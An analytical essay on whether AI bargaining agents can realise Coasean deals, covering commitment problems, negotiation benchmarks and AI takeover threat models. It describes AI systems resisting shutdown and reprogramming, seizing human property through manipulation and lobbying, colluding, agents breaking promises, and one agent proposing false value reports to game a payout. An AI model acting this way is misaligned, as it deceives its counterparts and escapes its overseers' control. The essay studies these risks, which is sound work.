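Several readers who replied to Krier on the Cosmos Institute website had similar misgivings. One wrote that much of this world of prices is already possible, and that people "hate" it. Another objected to Krier's idea that a health insurer's agent could examine a customer's eating habits and offer a lower premium for buying less sugar, because the insurer would then have data about the customer's diet. A few comments can't show how common such feelings are, but if they are common, easier bargaining would not make people like the results.

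The philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski reply, in *Markets Without Limits* (2016), that people may sell anything they may give away. Banning a sale also leaves a poor seller just as poor, with one fewer option. This reply is strong when a person's choice affects only what is hers, but it is weaker for the beach, because a family that refused the £50 would still lose the beach as it was if everyone else sold.

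### Voting on the starting rights

Krier proposes letting democratic politics change the starting rights. This would make them easier to accept, and in the factory example a vote for clean air would stop the smoke. But Krier also describes today's political systems as slow, captured and dysfunctional. Until those systems improve, people would be bargaining from rights they have little power to change.

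Wealth also affects the price at which people would sell the same right. Suppose everyone may forbid smoke, and a company would gain 2,000 from a factory that could go on either of two sites. The poor resident lives next to one site and would accept 1,500. Someone with ten times her money and the same dislike of smoke lives next to the other and would want 15,000. The company builds next to the poor resident and pays her. She is better off by her own judgement, and also compared with a law that let the company pollute without paying. This supports Krier's claim that poor districts would gain. But the smoke still goes where people are poor, and voters who wanted clean air for everyone might not endorse that.

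### One person, one vote

Krier's equal votes on community values would prevent a rich person from outbidding a poor one. But as with the ten homeowners, a majority can impose losses on a minority that are larger than the majority's gains. A minority that suffers from smoke would therefore be safer with a right to clean air than with a vote.

Equal votes also protect people from wealth only if nobody can buy the votes. A developer who expected to lose by 60 to 40 would need to buy just 11 of the 100 votes. Secret ballots discourage bribery because a voter can't prove how she voted, but an AI agent that voted on her behalf could keep a record that proved it. If the same agents bargained and voted, the system would have to prevent them from revealing their votes.

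Somebody must also decide which questions go to a vote. The factory owner would call the smoke a commercial matter to be settled by bidding, where his 1,000 beats the resident's 200, while the neighbours would call it a question of community values to be settled by a vote. Krier expects agents to switch easily between bidding and voting, but the choice between them can determine the result, so it needs as much democratic approval as the starting rights do.

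### Public agents and equal credits

Krier's proposal for publicly funded agents follows the example of Sweden's school vouchers. The vouchers would be generous for matters such as healthcare choices and democratic decisions, but would not cover disputes about garage parking. Alternatively, everyone could receive the same allowance of computing power to use as they liked, so no official would have to decide which services were essential.

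Either scheme would help people who had no agent or a poor one. Suppose a weak agent gets its principal only 20 of the 100 when the other side has a fallback of 40. An agent as good as the other side's would raise her share to 30. She would need an equal fallback to reach 50, and a voucher doesn't give her one. In the factory example, the resident's 200 would not be enough even if she had a perfect agent.

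Agents can sometimes improve a person's fallback by finding alternatives. A tenant whose agent has found three other flats is in a stronger position with her landlord. But the landlord's agent can look for other tenants too, and searching won't help the resident who wants less smoke from the factory, because only the factory can agree to cut it.

The equal budgets that Tomašev and colleagues propose go further, because they would equalise what people can bid as well as the agents that bid for them, but only for resources bought with special credits. Tomašev and colleagues discuss letting people exchange these credits for ordinary money, under regulation. If exchange were unrestricted, a rich user could buy more credits, and a poor one might sell hers to pay the rent. If the law banned exchange, budgets would stay equal, but the resident could not use her credits to pay a factory owner who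 wanted money.

If the resident were given enough money to have about 1,160 to spend instead of 230, she could offer the owner just over 1,000, and the air would be clean under either law. Giving her an equal agent can't achieve this. Many economists would therefore address inequality through taxes and benefits and leave people free to bargain. This is probably the optimists' best answer, but it depends on a government willing to redistribute, since the people who would pay the taxes have no reason to agree to them in a voluntary bargain.

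## The objection from power: agreements that cannot be enforced

Many remedies for failed bargains need someone who can enforce agreements. Coase's solution for the two factories and the laundry relied on penalties for breaking the deal, and redistribution relies on a state that can collect taxes. When nobody can enforce an agreement, a deal that would benefit both sides may fail because one side can't bind itself to keep it. Economists call this a commitment problem. A court or a locked account could solve it in the case of the factory owner who might switch off the filter at night, but it is much harder to solve when one side is stronger than any court.

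### What an enforcer adds

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* introduces CT-Bench, a benchmark that measures how much enforcement helps AI agents. Two copies of the same model play on a board of 16 coloured squares. Both start in one corner and try to reach the opposite one, and a player must give up a chip of the matching colour to enter a square. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, so they often need each other's help. A player scores 20 points for reaching the opposite corner, plus 5 for every chip it has left, but scores nothing if it doesn't get there.

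In the main version of the game, players promise to give each other chips for later moves, and they can break these promises. Six models, all now old, played 80 boards each. On average they failed to honour 32% of their promises, sometimes because they had run out of the right chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B, a small open model.

The players could also negotiate a contract before the game. In the most successful kind, they agreed who would pay for which squares, and the software moved the chips automatically. A player with too few chips to pay scored zero for the whole game.

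| Type of contract | Joint score, as a share of the maximum | Games in which both players reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% |
| Payments for squares, written in code | 89% | 79% |
| Payments for squares, in ordinary language | 75% | 57% |
| Sharing of points at the end, written in code | 78% | 62% |

Another model decided which moves the contracts in ordinary language covered. These contracts did badly mainly because players with a contract made fewer further deals, often reasoning that it already gave them what they needed.

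The coded contracts for squares seem to have worked by preventing broken promises. In another version of the game, the players swapped chips on the spot, so they had no promises to break, and the same contracts raised the joint score only from 81% to 84%. Most of the improvement in the main version came from the three models that had scored lowest without a contract, while the other three hardly changed.

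On half of the boards, one player could reach the goal alone and the other could not. On these boards, the coded contracts for squares raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. So an enforcer can help the weaker side a lot, at least when the stronger side agrees to a contract.

Some boards also gave one player control of the last squares before the goal. Once that player had secured its own route, it no longer needed its partner and could refuse to pay for the partner's final move. Without a contract, it broke its promises at these squares 30% of the time. A contract to share points gave it a reason to help its partner finish, and the rate fell to 21%.

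But no player in CT-Bench can switch off, bribe or rewrite the software that enforces the contracts. The results are therefore good evidence about agents that are weaker than their enforcer, but not about whether an agent would keep a contract it had the power to ignore.

### When the balance of power shifts

Political scientists have long studied agreements that cannot be enforced, because no court can overrule a powerful country. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why countries fight when agreeing in advance to the likely result would save both sides lives and money.

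Suppose A and B have 100 to divide. If they fight, the winner takes everything, but each side uses up 5 in the fight. A would win with probability 0.9, so fighting is worth 85 to A (90 − 5) and 5 to B (10 − 5). Any split that gives A between 85 and 95 is better for both than a fight. More generally, if A wins with probability p and the two sides use up c_A and c_B in a fight, measured as shares of the prize, both prefer any split that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. Fighting is the disagreement point here, and it sets the range of possible bargains as a legal right did for the factory and its neighbour.

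Suppose they agree that A will get 88. A then grows stronger, and its chance of winning rises to 0.99. Fighting is now worth 94 to A, so it will accept no less. The agreement on 88 fails unless somebody can enforce it.

B may see this coming and decide to fight before its chance of winning falls. Suppose there will be 100 to divide every year for 30 years, one fight would settle who gets all of it, fighting costs B 5, and A's chance of winning will rise from 0.9 to 0.99 after the first year. If B fights now, it has a 10% chance of winning 3,000, which is worth 295 after the cost of fighting. If it waits, the most A can give it in the first year is 100. After that, A need only offer B the value of a late fight, which is a 1% chance of 2,900 minus the cost of 5, or 24. Waiting therefore gives B at most 124, so it does better to fight now, even though it will probably lose.

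Both sides would have preferred a binding promise by A to pay B 10 a year. B would have received 300 and A 2,700, each 5 more than they could expect from the fight. If the money were going to last only ten years, A could have kept the peace without a binding promise by paying B enough in the first year.

Fearon points out that B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, and that this can happen even when both sides know everything about each other. AI agents could therefore face the same problem even if they had no private information.

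A concession can itself shift the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war. People who sold control of power stations or data centres to a much stronger party might likewise have to bargain from a weaker position next time.

An advantage to striking first can rule out a stable peace. Suppose A would win 95% of the time if it attacked first but only 80% if B attacked first. To prefer peace to attacking, A would need at least 90 and B at least 15, but they have only 100 to share. Fearon doubts that such extreme cases are common. He thinks first-strike advantages and shifts in power more often lead to war in combination with other causes, such as private information.

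Drawing lots can settle disputes over things that can't be divided, but it still needs an enforcer. A and B could roll a ten-sided die instead of fighting, with one number giving B the whole prize. But if B's number came up, A could fight anyway and would win nine times out of ten. B's chance of keeping the prize would be 1%, compared with 10% in a straight fight.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to countries racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A country that expected to fall behind would have a reason to attack before its rival succeeded.

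### Who can bind the ruler?

Within a country, the state normally enforces agreements, but no higher power enforces the state's own promises. If the Coase theorem extended to politics, societies would end up with efficient policies whoever held power, because those who stood to gain from a better policy could pay the powerful to adopt it. *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (Acemoglu, 2003) argues that the theorem does not extend this way because people in power can't commit not to use that power.

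Suppose a ruler takes 60 a year from an economy that produces 100, and the economy would produce 150 if he left. His subjects could pay him 70 a year to go and would still keep 80, twice what they have now. But once he has gone, they have no reason to pay him. If they pay him before he goes, he can keep the money and stay. A court can't help, because whoever holds power also controls the court.

*The Political Coase Theorem*, which reports a laboratory experiment, broadly supports this explanation. Groups did better when their members had more ways to commit themselves, even when committing meant shifting power from one player to another.

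Coasean bargaining depends on the state in the same way. A resident's right to clean air is a promise that the state will stop the factory from polluting unless she agrees to it. If the factory owner becomes strong enough to control the state, he can decide whether it keeps that promise.

### Losing property without a war

In Krier's scheme, agents act for people, and a court can make a company pay the clean air fee. The commitment problem is more serious if some AI systems pursue goals of their own, or if a few people control agents far more capable than everybody else's. States can currently overpower any company within their borders. If that stopped being true, people's property rights might fail as the agreement on 88 did.

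Some pessimists argue that such AI systems could take almost everything most people own without breaking the law. Companies already use manipulative advertising, small print and lobbying, and AI systems much smarter than any company, with no concern for people's welfare, could use the same methods. A household that lost 2% of its wealth each year to slightly bad deals would lose half of it in about 35 years. Where the law protected people, the AI systems could lobby to change it.

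The pessimists compare this to the enclosures in England, when Parliament allowed landowners to fence off land that villagers had farmed or grazed in common. Others reply that enclosure probably helped farms produce more, and that living standards later rose for every class. The pessimists answer that this did little for the villagers who lost their way of life and spent the rest of their lives as poor labourers. They fear that this time the winners could be the AI systems and a handful of people, and that the economy might grow enormously while most people became poorer. The result could still be Pareto efficient, since returning anything to the losers would make the new owners worse off.

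On this view, people would keep their property only if the most powerful AI systems, or whoever controlled them, cared about human welfare. Bargaining rules would not protect people. The argument assumes that the AI systems don't care and that people have no comparable agents on their side. The second assumption may be wrong, since a loyal agent of similar ability could read the small print and turn down bad deals. The argument is harder to answer when it comes to legislation, because an agent that protects one household's savings can't stop a legislature from changing the law.

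### Peace through trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) think the law could give even an AI with its own goals a reason to leave people alone. They consider systems that are at least as capable as people, can carry out long plans, and have goals somewhat different from ours. Today, the company that built such a system would own it. The company would want to shut it down or reprogram it, since a system that shares 80% of the company's goals is worth much more than one that shares 40%. The AI would want to prevent this, because it couldn't achieve its goals if it were switched off or changed.

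The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. Some made-up numbers show how it works:

| | The AI keeps the peace | The AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 50 for people, 50 for the AI | 0 for people, 70 for the AI |
| People attack | 70 for people, 0 for the AI | 20 for people, 20 for the AI |

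If the AI doesn't attack, people get 70 by attacking and 50 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, people get 20 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. The AI faces the same choice, so both attack and each gets 20.

A peace treaty would not solve this, because nobody would be left to sue after a serious breach. Threatening the AI with punishment would also achieve little, since it already expects people to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more capable.

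They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might then provide a cure for a cancer in return for computing power, which it could use for its own goals. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce, and there could be billions of them. If this trade were worth 30 to each side in the example, peace would give each of them 80, more than the 70 from attacking. An AI that owned property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it.

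The trade must be worth more to each side than what that side could gain by attacking. If the trade added only 10, peace would be worth 60 and both sides would still attack. Even when it adds 30, the best response to an attack is to attack, so each side must also expect the other to keep the peace.

The argument therefore depends on people continuing to have something valuable to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect this to last longer than many people think, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI could earn $1,000 an hour from research, and could do in one hour some cleaning that would take a person three. Doing the cleaning itself would cost the AI $1,000 in lost research income, so it would gain by hiring a person for less than about $333 an hour. But if it could run a robot that cleaned as fast as the person for $5 an hour, it would pay the person no more than $5 an hour. Comparative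 advantage can ensure that some trade is worthwhile, but that trade may be worth too little to keep the peace.

Trade may also shift the balance of power. Salib and Goldstein consider the worry that AI systems would use their new rights to become stronger, but think this is less likely to make them more dangerous than it seems. However, people who expected their work to lose its value in ten years would be in B's position. They would have a reason to act against the AI while they still could, and the AI would know it.

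### A ruler with a stake in its subjects

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks what would restrain an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and seeks only to acquire resources. He starts with an AI that people can still punish. It will trade instead of stealing if the threat is credible, which requires that people lose less by punishing the AI than by tolerating the theft.

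He then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals. If it takes everything, people will move what they can to the territory of a rival that takes less. A patient AI will take only part of what they produce, so that they stay.

If people have nowhere to go, the AI still has a reason for restraint, because robbing them completely would leave it with less to take later. Suppose it could seize 100 this year but would then get only 20 a year, because people would have little reason to produce more. Alternatively, it could collect a tax of 60 every year. Let δ be the value it places on a unit of income next year compared with one this year. In Thompson's model, it chooses the tax if

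δ(100 − 20) ≥ 100 − 60,

so it needs to value next year's income at least half as much as this year's. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can be backed up and so has no natural lifespan.

His bleakest case is an AI that will deal with people only once. People can respond by producing only enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance, which it will do if it is patient enough and would gain more from trading with people than from ignoring them. The argument is based on a study of traders and bandits in precolonial west central Africa, and it assumes that the AI can't force people to work.

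Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they have no rival to turn to, and the AI is impatient. This makes catastrophe look less likely than many people assume, but only if the AI needs what people produce. Suppose it could seize their land and factories and use machines to produce 70 a year from them. It would then get 100 this year and 70 a year afterwards, which is better than a tax of 60 a year however patient it is, and a more patient AI would gain even more. Like Salib and Goldstein, Thompson relies on comparative advantage to explain why human output would still be valuable.

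Rivalry among AI systems would not protect people if the systems agreed on how much to take, because people would then gain nothing by moving. Thompson lists collusion as one way people could end up trapped.

Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, such as by polluting. People might then pay it to stop, as Coase's argument suggests, if they could define and enforce the terms cheaply enough. Thompson adds that greater harm would give them more reason to find a way to pay. But having a reason to pay doesn't give people anything the AI wants, just as the poor resident's dislike of smoke didn't give her 1,000 to offer the factory owner. They would also need someone to make the AI keep the deal.

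Even if the model is right, few people would endorse the results. Thompson accepts that the model covers slavery, in which a patient AI would give the people it enslaved food, health care and education if this made them more productive. They might prefer this to the AI taking everything at once, but only because it had left them nothing better.

### Watching the powerful

Krier raises Acemoglu's problem himself and calls it "tricky". He answers that agents would record prices and payments publicly, which would make it harder for anyone in power to take property or accept bribes unnoticed. He adds that AI could audit public spending, look for signs of corruption and warn when an industry was gaining control of its regulator.

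These measures would catch people who break the rules in secret. But A demands 94 instead of 88 openly, and seeing this doesn't stop A. Transparency helps in such a case only if it makes A lose more by breaking the agreement, for example because voters turn against A or officials refuse to carry out its orders. With a 99% chance of winning, A will keep to the agreement if it would lose at least 11 by fighting instead of 5, since fighting would then be worth no more than 88. So transparency can be useful even if A keeps its power, as long as it makes people willing and able to impose a large enough loss.

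Whose information is visible also matters. In CT-Bench, GPT-4.1 played some games in which the players could see each other's positions while negotiating, and others in which neither could. On boards where one player could reach the goal alone, contracts to share points promised that player a net average of 12.9 points when both positions were visible and 5.1 when they were hidden. Knowing how much its partner needed help let the stronger player demand more points in return. Krier would instead use audits to reveal what the powerful are doing, and keep individuals' preferences private.

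Krier's answer works best while power is spread among many people and agents, as he expects it to be. But he also expects the state to be gradually automated. Today, a ruler who wants to seize people's property needs officials, judges and soldiers to help, and any of them may refuse. If AI systems that always obeyed the ruler replaced them, the cost of breaking the agreement could fall below 11 again, however good the audits were.

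## Can AI agents overcome private information? The experiments

If good deals fail because the two sides hide their reservation prices, letting AI agents see each other's should help. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running the same markets while varying how much information the agents had. The experiments used ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. In most runs, copies of a single model played every role, each instructed to gain as much as possible for itself.

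The three markets were an auction, a swap of goods, and haggling over the price of a single item. At the lowest level of disclosure, each agent knew only its own valuations. At the middle level, it also learned something general about the others, such as which of two goods the other agent preferred. At the highest level, it saw everyone's exact valuations.

### When knowing more costs deals

In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each wanted to trade one unit and submitted one sealed price. The software matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. At the middle level of disclosure, the agents knew how the buyers ranked by value and how the sellers ranked by cost.

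Exact values reduced the gains for nine of the ten models, in some cases drastically. These are some of the results, as shares of the largest possible gain:

| Model | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The auction still matched the right buyers with the right sellers. If every profitable pair had traded, the agents would have achieved more than 99% of the possible gain at either level. But when sellers saw exact values, they set their asking prices further above their costs, and buyers offered less with nine of the ten models.

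The factory example, where the filter costs the owner 300 and the harm to the neighbour is 600, shows how this can happen when each side submits a sealed offer. If they know little about each other, the owner might ask for 350 and the neighbour might offer 550, so they agree at the midpoint, 450. If the owner knows the harm and the neighbour knows the cost, the owner might ask for 550, since the neighbour could pay almost 600, and the neighbour might offer 350, since the owner could accept just over 300. Because each is trying to get most of the gain, the owner asks for more than the neighbour offers and they lose the deal.

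Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem can't explain these losses, because it applies only when values are hidden. Even when both sides know both values, they still have to make compatible offers. The agents in the auction had only one attempt, couldn't talk first, and ran at a low reasoning setting. A market with several rounds, or agents with a higher reasoning setting, might recover some of the loss.

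Each side may still look for the other's figures, even in a market where everyone would do better if neither side had them. Erdogan and colleagues tested four of the models, giving only one side the other's exact figures. The informed side's share of the gains rose every time, whether it was the buyers or the sellers.

### Finding a good trade and taking more of it

The swaps show the same conflict in more detail. In the main version, two agents held different amounts of two goods and could exchange up to eight messages. In one of the experiment's 90 markets, with the goods renamed here, A had four apples and one pear, and B had one apple and four pears. An apple was worth 10 to A and 60 to B, while a pear was worth 90 to A and 40 to B.

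| Trade | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four apples for four pears | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Four apples for one pear | 50 | 200 | 250 |

The agents can find the better trade knowing only that A prefers pears and B prefers apples. If B also knows A's exact values, it can work out that A would still gain from giving four apples for one pear. B can then demand that trade, which more than doubles its own gain and destroys 150 of value.

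Several strong models did this. With exact values instead of rankings, GPT-6 Sol's total gains fell from 97.7% of the maximum to 90.8%, and GPT-5.1's fell from 97.2% to 88.4%. In markets like the one above, where B had more room to make such demands, GPT-6 Sol's agents made them 1.50 times per negotiation, up from 0.63. B's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum total, and A's fell by 22.5%.

Exact values helped models that had struggled to find good trades. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 72.1% to 85.6%, and GPT-6 Luna from 68.9% to 79.0%. These models also made some greedy counteroffers, but they lost less from those than they gained from better proposals.

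With ten goods, swapping everything each side had in abundance now achieved only 43% to 72% of the maximum, so the agents had to work out which goods to leave out. Exact values raised the total gains of nine models, including GPT-5.1's from 63.8% to 80.4%, and left GPT-6 Sol's nearly unchanged. Neighbours in a dispute over noise, parking and building work could trade concessions on one issue for concessions on another, so disclosure may help more there than in a dispute over one filter.

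Talking also made up for some of the missing information. When GPT-5.1's agents knew only their own values, allowing twelve messages instead of two raised their gains by 30.6 percentage points. When they had exact values from the start, the extra messages added only 2.8 points. This test used six markets, but most other models showed the same pattern. The results support the optimists' claim that low-effort conversation can reveal worthwhile deals, at least when both agents benefit from finding them.

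In the third market, a buyer and a seller haggled over one item, so the price affected only how they divided the gain. When Grok 4.7's agents had six messages and knew the exact values, they always reached a deal, compared with 80% of the time when they knew only that some profitable price existed. But the deals became less even. Erdogan and colleagues scored each split from 0 if one side took everything to 1 for equal shares, and Grok's average among completed deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17, the score for a split of about 95 to 5. The agent that made the first offer usually got the larger share.

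More disclosure therefore made Grok's bargaining more efficient but its deals harder to endorse. That wasn't true of every model. With six messages, seven of the ten models did better with exact values on a measure that combined reaching agreement with splitting evenly.

### Haggling with hidden limits

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) hid each side's reservation price from the other. They tested o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which all date from 2025 or earlier and have been replaced by much stronger models. For each of 600 listings for real products, every model bought from and sold to every model, including itself, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. A deal was possible for 400 of the listings, where the buyer's limit was at least as high as the seller's, but no price could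 have suited both sides for the other 200.

When a worthwhile deal existed, the agents usually made it. Average deal rates ranged from 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 98.0% for o3, both as buyers. Shares of the gain varied far more. On average, o3 took 77.0% as a seller and 47.2% as a buyer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash took only 24.3% as a buyer. Sellers had an advantage in this design because they named the first price.

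o3 lost few deals by bargaining hard. When selling, it opened at about three times the lowest price it could accept, then made large concessions. The other models opened at about twice their lowest acceptable price. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, yet it had the smallest share and the lowest deal rate. An agent that tries to be agreeable may not help its principal, even if she mainly wants a deal.

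Some agents made deals at a loss. This was rare when a deal could be profitable for both sides, but when no such deal existed, GPT-4.1 accepted a price below its own limit in 11.5% of its sales to o3, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. Their instructions prohibited such deals and required them to calculate the result before accepting. When o3 sold to a copy of itself, it never made this mistake.

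The agents' deal rates of 86% to 98% don't show that they overcame the theorem, because private information was a much smaller obstacle in these listings than in the example with costs and harms spread evenly from 0 to 1,000. In that example, even the best rule completed only 56% of worthwhile deals. For an item advertised on Craigslist at $100, the experiment drew the seller's limit from between $30 and $45 and the buyer's from between $20 and $105. A fixed price of $45, with no negotiation, would have completed 89% of the worthwhile sales and secured 98% of the possible gain.

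*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a study of supply chains, gives a better comparison. It covers 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A retailer knew whether demand for a product would be high or low, while its supplier knew only that the two were equally likely. They bargained over how many units to order and what to pay. The retailer had a reason to play down demand so that the supplier would accept less money.

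Liang and Xu compared the agents' play with equilibrium play in the same game, where each side uses its best strategy given what it knows. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gain. Equilibrium play would have captured almost 100%, because only one side had private information and it could take just two values. The way the agents played therefore accounts for nearly all of the missing 4.6%.

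The agents also took 2.98 rounds on average to agree, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. The game made later agreements worth less, and after this adjustment the agents kept 66.2% of the gain, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium. AI agents can exchange offers in seconds, so real delays may reduce the gain much less than this. The extra rounds were also useful, since the most capable models took longest and captured 98.9% of the gain before the adjustment for delay.

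The weakest group of models signed contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and 0.0% for the strongest. These mistakes seem to disappear as models improve, and a simple profit check could prevent many of them anyway.

### People, chips and barter

Only one of these experiments had people and AI agents play the same games. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. In each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap that either of the others could accept. Two language models that are now old and a Bayesian program written for the purpose then played the same games.

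The program began by treating every possible set of values as equally likely. Whenever another player accepted or refused an offer, it discarded the values that didn't fit, and it proposed whichever swap had the highest expected profit. The table gives each group's total gain as a share of the maximum:

| Players | Two colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 54% |
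| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian program | 74% | 73% |

With two colours, GPT-4o's lead over people could easily be due to chance. The maximum is calculated as if somebody knew all the values, so private information may explain part of every group's shortfall. But the Bayesian program, which had no more information than the others, secured 73% with four colours, so at least 19 points of GPT-4o's shortfall were avoidable in principle. The program succeeded partly because it accepted any swap that left it better off. A principal might have earned more with a program that held out for better terms.

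Agents sometimes fail even when they have no reason to hide information. In an essay on the economist Alex Imas's website, Imas and Krishnan describe a barter experiment in which each agent started with one good and wanted a different one. For example, one agent might have apples and want bread, another have bread and want cheese, and a third have cheese and want apples. No two of them can make a swap that satisfies both, so one has to accept a good it doesn't want and trade it for the one it does.

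Once there were 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half the attempts succeeded. A central planner helped only slightly. Letting the agents issue IOUs did not help much either, and the agents never began using them as money. When Imas and Krishnan added money and an exchange where agents could post bids and offers, every agent got what it wanted.

The agents had no reservation prices to conceal, so the experiment tests search and coordination. It counts against the idea that clever agents can do without institutions, but it also shows that a simple institution can achieve a lot. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, a sequel by the same two writers, reports that using AI to draw out people's preferences improves matches, but argues that markets will still be necessary if everyone has their own agent.

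### The case for a mediator

A mediator could use exact values to find the best trade without letting either side exploit them. Erdogan and colleagues tried this with four models in 30 of the two-good markets. A third copy of the model saw the information and proposed one trade to maximise the total gain. The two agents then privately accepted or refused it.

When the experimenters gave the mediator exact values, it came close to the maximum, but when it had only rankings, or no information about values, direct negotiation beat it. The agents could learn from each other by talking, while the mediator had to make its proposal without asking anything. Agents negotiating directly did better with rankings than with exact values.

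In real life the mediator would have to get those values from the parties. In the apples and pears example, if both sides are honest, a mediator that maximises the total gain proposes four apples for four pears, and B gains 80. But suppose B claims that a pear is worth 95 to it instead of 40. Moving pears to A, who values them at 90, then appears to reduce the total gain, so the mediator proposes the fewest pears that A would accept for its four apples, which is one. B gains 200, and the total falls from 400 to 250. B's lie produces the same outcome as its greedy counteroffer would have in direct negotiation.

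AI agents do consider such lies. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) includes a conversation between two agents that would receive tokens in proportion to the values they reported. One agent, whose true value was 1, suggested that both report 10 and pointed out that there was no penalty for a false report. The other, whose true value was 80, had already said it would prefer to be truthful. But it also stood to gain from honesty, since honest reports from both agents would have given it 80 of every 81 tokens.

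In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Omer Madmon and Moshe Tennenholtz of the Technion argue that mediators should step in earlier, when people choose their agents. In their example, two people pick agents to bargain over a contract. Each saves money by using a cheap model, and one also adds a tool that improves her bargaining position. Each ends up with a payoff of 3.90. If both had used better models and she had gone without the tool, they would have got 3.91 and 4.23, but neither has a reason to switch alone.

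A platform could ban the tool. Both people would still choose cheap models, but the total payoff would rise from 7.80 to 8.47. The person who had used the tool might object, because her payoff would fall from 3.90 to 3.85.

Madmon and Tennenholtz then applied the idea to published results from 13 models bargaining with one another. Limiting the choice to some of Google's Gemini models raised the total payoff by about 11%. Recommending particular pairs of models, with vouchers for people who followed the advice, raised it by about 30%. The vouchers cost about a tenth of the original total payoff. These figures are calculated from average results, and nobody has yet tried the vouchers on real users.

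The calculations also assume that the mediator knows what each person gains from every combination of agents. Madmon and Tennenholtz leave private information, the hardest part of the problem, to future research. The impossibility theorem applies even to a well-meaning AI mediator. Unless the mediator blocked some worthwhile trades or found a subsidy, a principal could often gain by having her agent lie to it.

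### Telling mistakes from unavoidable losses

The theorem limits what even perfect bargainers can achieve, so when a particular model missed a deal in the experiments, the failure may have been a mistake or an unavoidable result of private information.

Some mistakes are obvious without any theory. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 was selling an item that cost it 22.4 and falsely claimed that an offer of 25 was below its cost. The buyer raised its offer to 26 in the second-to-last message. Sonnet could then only accept or refuse, and it refused, giving up a certain profit of 3.6. In another negotiation, the software had to block Sonnet from paying 55 for an item it valued at 41.4, a price Sonnet had recommended rejecting in its own private notes.

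In other cases, researchers need to know how well the best rules could do, which varies from market to market. Much recent theory, including *Single-Sample Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (2026), is about how close self-financing, voluntary rules can come to full efficiency. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best such rules always secure at least half the possible gain, and that no higher guarantee is possible. The best rules could secure 84% of the gain in the filter example and at least 98% for the Craigslist item, so an agent that secured 80% would have come close to the best rules in the first case but fallen well short of them in the second.

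Testing agents against each other also makes it hard to tell which one caused a failure. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a set of price negotiations for testing AI agents, uses the simulated environment to check each agent's conduct, so researchers can trace a failure to the agent itself.

A test for the filter example could start in the same way. Researchers would draw the cost and the harm at random from 0 to 1,000, tell the agent how they drew them, and include cases where no deal is worthwhile. (Erdogan and colleagues left such cases out of their haggling experiment, so the 84% benchmark doesn't apply there.) The agent would then make a single sealed offer to a program that always plays the neighbour's best strategy from the simple auction.

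An owner whose filter costs 300 does best to ask this program for 450, which earns 101 on average, compared with 76 for asking 600. If the harm is 600, the program offers 483, so an agent that asked for 600 lost the deal by its own mistake. If the harm is only 500, an agent that asked for 450 also missed a deal, but it had asked for the best price given what it knew.

Next, two AI agents would bargain over thousands of such cases, using any method they liked. If they secured 70% of the possible gain, at least 14 of the missing 30 percentage points would be due to how they bargained, because a simple auction can reach 84%. Researchers could then repeat the cases with both figures public. If some deals still failed, the cause would probably be clashing demands of the kind Erdogan and colleagues found.

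If the agents secured 95%, they would have exceeded the benchmark without contradicting the theorem. Two agents that told each other the truth would secure 100%, but their principals might not keep them truthful, since the neighbour could often save money by having her agent understate the harm. Principals already have ways to adjust their agents. Liang and Xu found that changing the level of patience in the agents' instructions affected how they split the gain far more than changing the model's capability did.

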